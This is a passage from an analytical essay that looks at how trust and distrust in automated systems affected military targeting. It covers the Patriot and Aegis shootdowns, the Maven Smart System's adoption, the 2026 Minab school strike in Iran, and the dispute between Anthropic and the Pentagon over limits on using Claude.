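Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attribute the two accidents to how each service used its system. Patriot and Aegis can perform similar tasks automatically, but the Army made automatic operation the default and taught crews to trust it. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track, gave them the final say and warned them that equipment could fail. Disasters occurred under both approaches, which the three authors describe as biased toward the machine in the Army and toward people in the Navy.

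The evidence about the Army is strong because British and American investigators separately criticized the same training. The evidence about the Navy is weaker. The training manual that Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote dates from 1991, three years after the accident, and may reflect lessons from it. The manual also includes the instruction that, if time is short and a contact does not answer the transponder query, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", so it is not simply a warning against trusting machines.

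The Vincennes crew did not reject the machine in the way "algorithm aversion" suggests, either. They accepted the military code from one piece of equipment, even though a sailor reported querying the aircraft again and getting only the civilian-type code. They then overlooked or misread the altitude on their consoles. There is no record of anyone seeing that the aircraft was climbing and deciding that Aegis must be wrong. The adviser trusted colleagues more than the console, which fits a Navy bias toward people. But the captain's changes to the control room also contributed, because they gave the adviser the extra job of relaying reports by radio and left an inexperienced officer in a post that might have provided a second check.

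The error each crew could make also depended on whether its system was right. Following Patriot's false classification was fatal, while the Vincennes crew erred by overlooking a climb that Aegis had recorded correctly. A more sceptical Navy team in the Patriot crew's position would still have had no reply from the Tornado and no view of the wider airspace, and might have fired anyway. A Patriot crew on the Vincennes might have trusted the altitude reading if they had looked at it.

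*Machine Failing* (2024) uses both accidents as evidence for another cause: flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software. These flaws explain the broad pattern Patriot used to identify missiles and the missing altitude display on the Vincennes better than a military service's attitude to machines does. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argues that the conditions for oversight are mostly fixed by the time a system enters service. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Navy planned to change the displays and test Aegis operators psychologically.

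High stakes may explain why both crews fired, since doing nothing seemed deadly in each case, as it did in the drone experiments where people deferred heavily to a robot. Stakes cannot explain why only one crew followed its machine, because both crews thought they were about to be hit. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, watched the same airliner and judged it harmless, partly because its course would not bring it close to the Sides. The captain was in less danger than the Vincennes crew but was also not fighting gunboats, so this rough comparison cannot separate the effect of stakes from that of workload.

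The Army later added a coordination centre to Patriot battalions, modelled on the control rooms of the Navy's Aegis ships, so that two people in a van would no longer make firing decisions alone. Hawley's team observed a test of this arrangement in 2006 and found that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that cause them, were still far too common. Training was again inadequate, and the system sometimes lost or confused tracks. Nobody's life depended on the test, so these errors can occur without the fear of being killed.

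## How trust and distrust shaped the adoption of AI targeting in the United States

Patriot and Aegis crews judged one radar track at a time, using software that followed rules engineers had written. The Maven Smart System uses machine learning to pick out possible targets across a whole region and helps officers choose which to strike and with what weapon. People approve the strikes, so Maven is a decision-support system. It was used in an exercise in North Carolina in 2020 and in a war on Iran in 2026. Its history helps show whose trust led to its adoption and whether anyone's distrust held it back.

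### From an army exercise to 80,000 users

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. According to Lawfare, an online legal publication, a startup trained the AI used in the first demonstration for $120,000, and that AI only put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a far more capable system. Computer vision software draws yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite images and drone video, and analysts check the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the weapons within reach and order the strike without leaving the program.

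The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys to crises at short notice, did much of the early testing. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an evening in 2020 when the software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images and prompted soldiers to confirm it. Once they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, reports that a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the best-known targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. This comparison is about efficiency and does not show how often either cell chose the wrong target.

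Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

The corps' exercises gave soldiers a good basis for judging when to trust the software. Developers worked in 90-day cycles, and soldiers tried out the result at the end of each one. When soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with the developers to improve it. Most later users cannot have had this experience, so they had to base their initial confidence in Maven on how it had performed for others. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, based on a claim by Palantir, the data company that builds the system, that the number doubles every six months.

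Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. An analyst who preferred their own judgement to Maven's labels at that time was not showing algorithm aversion, because Maven was less accurate. CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically since the 2023–2024 exercises.

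Speed explains why the Army wanted Maven anyway. Suppose that analysts can examine 100 objects in a day and the software can examine 1,000, at the accuracy rates in the Pentagon data:

| | Objects examined | Identified correctly | Identified incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Analysts alone** | 100 | 84 | 16 |
| **Software alone** | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |

The software makes about 7 times as many correct identifications and 25 times as many errors. Its value depends on how many of those errors people catch, and they have less time to catch each one if commanders also expect faster decisions.

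Senior officers took Maven beyond the corps. General Michael Kurilla championed the system while he was there, and according to Probasco he judged its developers by how efficient targeting became, whether or not they met their planned milestones. C4ISRNET, a defence publication, reports that Kurilla brought elements of Maven with him when he moved to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. In February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify them. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, says this was the first time the US military publicly linked Maven to particular strikes.

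Some officers had doubts at first. LLMBase, an AI news site, reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth once questioned whether Maven skipped crucial steps in choosing targets, but by September 2024 was praising it as his agency's "marquee targeting program". Experience may have changed his mind, but by then he also headed the agency that ran much of Maven, and people in such posts rarely criticize their own programmes in public.

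### Checks on the targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what CSIS says was possible without it. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says Maven combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike each target and suggested how to attack.

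Maven did not have to find all of these targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that Central Command keeps a list of fixed sites that intelligence staff have compiled over decades and military lawyers scrutinize. People review each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can request a software comparison of old and new satellite images.

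Other checks had become much weaker. Congress told the Pentagon in a 2019 law to reduce civilian casualties, and the Pentagon later hired about 166 people for that work, according to Lawfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the teams by 90 percent, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. If checking one target for signs of civilians takes 10 minutes, one person would need about 21 eight-hour days to check 1,000 targets, while ten people would need about two. ProPublica adds that President Trump and his aides broadened the categories of permitted targets and let lower-ranking officials authorize lethal force.

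### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children. Iranian state media report that 168 children and 14 adults died. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

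Trump at first blamed Iran, but The New York Times (2026) reported within two weeks that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault. Satellite images and videos of the site also pointed to an American strike. The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a wall had separated the two since 2015. American target data still listed the whole site as military. An analyst had noticed the school in 2019, but the analyst's note was in a tool that wasn't linked to the target database, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

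#### Accounts of the part AI played

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Former military officials similarly told Albergotti that the people who built and reviewed the target list missed the school, which an internet search would have revealed. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since software is good at comparing satellite images.

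Later reports gave AI a larger role. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, published in September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review listed over-reliance on AI as a cause, along with outdated intelligence and the staff cuts. The newsletter's headline, which says the Pentagon blames AI, overstates this finding. Maven had reduced hours of work on target lists to minutes, and some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that a human had probably made the final decision, which is compatible with that report.

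Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, some of Maven's users were relying on it for a check that Palantir did not think it was supposed to perform. That would be an error of omission, a form of automation bias. The aircraft identification experiment could not measure such errors, so the West Point cadets' good results are little evidence of whether officers would avoid them.

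The claims that the military used too much AI and that it used too little can both be true. People may have checked less carefully because they expected the software to find problems, while nobody asked for the satellite image comparison that might have revealed this problem.

Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that databases also contained warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets and instructed commanders to verify the information again, but did not identify the site as a school. If many targets carried the same warning, it would have drawn little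 attention to this one. On this evidence, over-reliance on AI describes only the mistake of some staff, who trusted Maven's lack of an alert too much. Their superiors overrode a correct warning from another system.

#### The unpublished findings

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, according to O'Connor. Lawmakers say an officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April. In May, the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)). In July, a US official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed further examination, while Trump doubted that any report could be conclusive. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame toward the software or away from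 it.

The delay may also have affected later strikes. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, and that Central Command had let only a few officers see what investigators had learned from interviews. An official replied that the independent investigation replaced the usual review. Either way, many officers still choosing targets in Iran lacked information that could have helped them judge when to doubt their data. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", which he said matters more than whether a human or a machine made the decision.

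### Four routes from trust to adoption

Trust or distrust could have influenced the use of Maven through its operators, the commanders who set procedures, the companies and engineers who supply the technology, or the voters and legislators who can restrict it.

#### Operators

Operators had the most influence during the early exercises, when their complaints led developers to change the software. Once the war began, an analyst who distrusted Maven's labels could spend longer checking them only by falling behind the pace commanders had set. The growth in users is evidence of reliance but only weak evidence of trust, because soldiers may have no practical alternative to a system their superiors give them.

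In Ukraine, distrust based on performance seems to have had more effect. Ukrainian drone companies told Air Force Times that they leave the final decision to strike to a human operator. A representative of one company, Aero Center, said that automatic targeting captured fewer than half of the targets because most were camouflaged. A drone operator can often see a miss immediately, whereas an analyst who adds a building to a target list may never learn that it was a school. The comparison with Iran is limited, though, because the Ukrainian drones hunt for hidden targets on a battlefield, while many of the targets in Iran were fixed sites on an existing list. It also relies on statements from a few companies, and other accounts describe autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine.

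#### Commanders

The evidence that trust shaped adoption is strongest for commanders. Kurilla's support took Maven from a corps to a regional command, and senior leaders decided how many targets to strike on the first day and how many people would check them for civilians. On 9 March 2026, nine days after the strike on the school, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. Officials had probably planned this before the war, and the strike did not stop it. The Pentagon then requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle management system in fiscal year 2027.

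It is less clear that commanders acted out of trust. If they knew the intelligence was old and approved the targets to save time, they were accepting a risk rather than overestimating the software. The same may be true of Israeli officers who reportedly used Lavender in strikes despite a known probability of error. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. A commander who believes striking more targets will win the war has a reason to adopt Maven even if its accuracy is in doubt.

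#### Companies and engineers

Google worked on Project Maven at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir soon took over as the main partner, and the project kept growing. By 2026, Google had agreed to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. The protest affected who did the work for several years, but there is no sign that it had a lasting effect on the military's capabilities.

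Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was a harder test because the military was already using the company's model, Claude. Palantir had brought Claude to classified networks under a partnership announced in November 2024, and Claude provided Maven's language model functions. According to The New York Times, Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets.

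According to CSIS, Anthropic and the Pentagon signed a contract in July 2025 that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the two sides renegotiated it in 2026, the Pentagon wanted to remove those restrictions and permit "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which requires Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from the products they use for Pentagon work, and Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed results at the time CSIS wrote.

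Futurism reports that the military kept relying on Claude during the offensive against Iran despite Anthropic's refusal, even after applying the label. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that Claude was hard to replace because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. That difficulty gave Anthropic some leverage, but only while it was the sole supplier. Michael promised that the Pentagon would never again depend on one model, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, so a future refusal by any one company will probably have less effect.

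Anthropic's limits would also not have prevented the strike in Minab if, as Petraeus believes, a human made the final decision. The limits applied to fully autonomous weapons, and Maven leaves approval to people. Many of the AI workers surveyed in 2019 and 2021 favored a similar limit on lethal force without supervision, which would have allowed Maven even if employers had adopted it.

Suppliers can also respond to distrust by changing the product. After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people missed. *Palantir's New Pitch* (TIME, 2026) reports that the company now emphasizes civilian protection because it expects a challenge from a divided Washington. This is perhaps the clearest case of distrust changing the system, although the changes added functions to Maven and did not reduce its use.

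#### Voters and legislators

Ipsos began the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues in January 2026, before the strike in Minab, so it provides a baseline for public opinion. Americans leaned toward approving the use of AI to identify targets for air strikes. Asking the same question again would show whether the strike changed their minds. O'Connor reports that support for the war has plunged, and that Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged it had probably contributed to Republican defeats in the midterm elections on 3 November. But people can turn against a war because of its cost or length, for example, without changing their view of AI targeting.

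Two other American polls from 2026 covered the principles at issue in the Anthropic dispute. The ITIF poll found that most Americans thought technology companies should be allowed to set limits on AI, and the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation found a large majority in favor of meaningful human judgement in decisions to use lethal force. Both results leaned toward Anthropic's side, though neither poll asked people to choose between the company and the Pentagon. Most respondents in the Quinnipiac University Poll distrusted the leaders of AI companies, but people can distrust both a company and the military and still want the company to be able to refuse.

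Public support for having a human approve each strike puts little pressure on Maven, because the Pentagon can reply that a human already does. Polls would put more pressure on the program if pollsters asked how long a person should spend on each target, or whether someone should check each target for civilians.

Members of Congress have asked such questions with little success. More than 120 Democrats wrote to Hegseth in March about the use of AI in choosing targets, and in July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into a strike on a school in Iran (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,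 critics warn*). The Pentagon has not published the findings, and pressure from Congress is not known to have slowed the use of Maven.

Legislators had more effect when they passed a law. The 2019 requirement to reduce civilian casualties led the Pentagon to create offices and hire staff, and the offices lasted until a new defense secretary cut them. Since the midterm elections, Congress may be more willing to use its control of the budget, for example by tying Maven's funding to how many people review its targets.

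### Training, testing and the wording on automation bias

Governments had recognized the risk of automation bias before the war. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision that states should train personnel who "use or approve the use of" military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". In May 2025, the draft text of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons included a call to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

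The declaration applies to military AI in general, including Maven, while the UN group's text is about autonomous weapons and may not apply to decision-support systems. The declaration's reference to people who approve the use of AI covers commanders as well as operators. The declaration is not legally binding, and the UN text was provisional. Both contain much less about the opposite problem of people rejecting good advice.

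Training that explained which checks Maven performed might have helped the staff who expected it to flag old intelligence. Based on the study of West Point cadets, Horowitz told Defense One that training could reduce automation bias. But the study did not test a training course, and it did not include commanders or a rush to prepare 1,000 targets. Even an officer who understands automation bias may still have only a minute to look at each target.

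Testing can reduce errors but may also make people less watchful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Each improvement to Maven could therefore make people less likely to catch its remaining mistakes. Palantir's new feature has the same weakness, because staff may take the absence of a flag as proof that a target is sound. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts suggest automatically checking sites against public services such as Google Maps. Such a check might have flagged the school in Minab, but it would have helped only if someone had acted on the result. Commanders had already bypassed one set of warnings, so an alert would probably be more useful if it blocked approval until a person had verified the site again.

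*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. Human control sometimes adds risk. The Navy, for example, tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during takeoff from an aircraft carrier, because the computer handles the launch more safely. American policy accordingly calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't require a person to control every action.

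Kahn thinks armed forces are well placed to manage automation bias because they control their own training, equipment testing and procedures. The events before the Minab strike suggest that this control can also weaken safeguards against it, since the leaders who could have required a second look at each target were also able to cut the staff who might have provided it.
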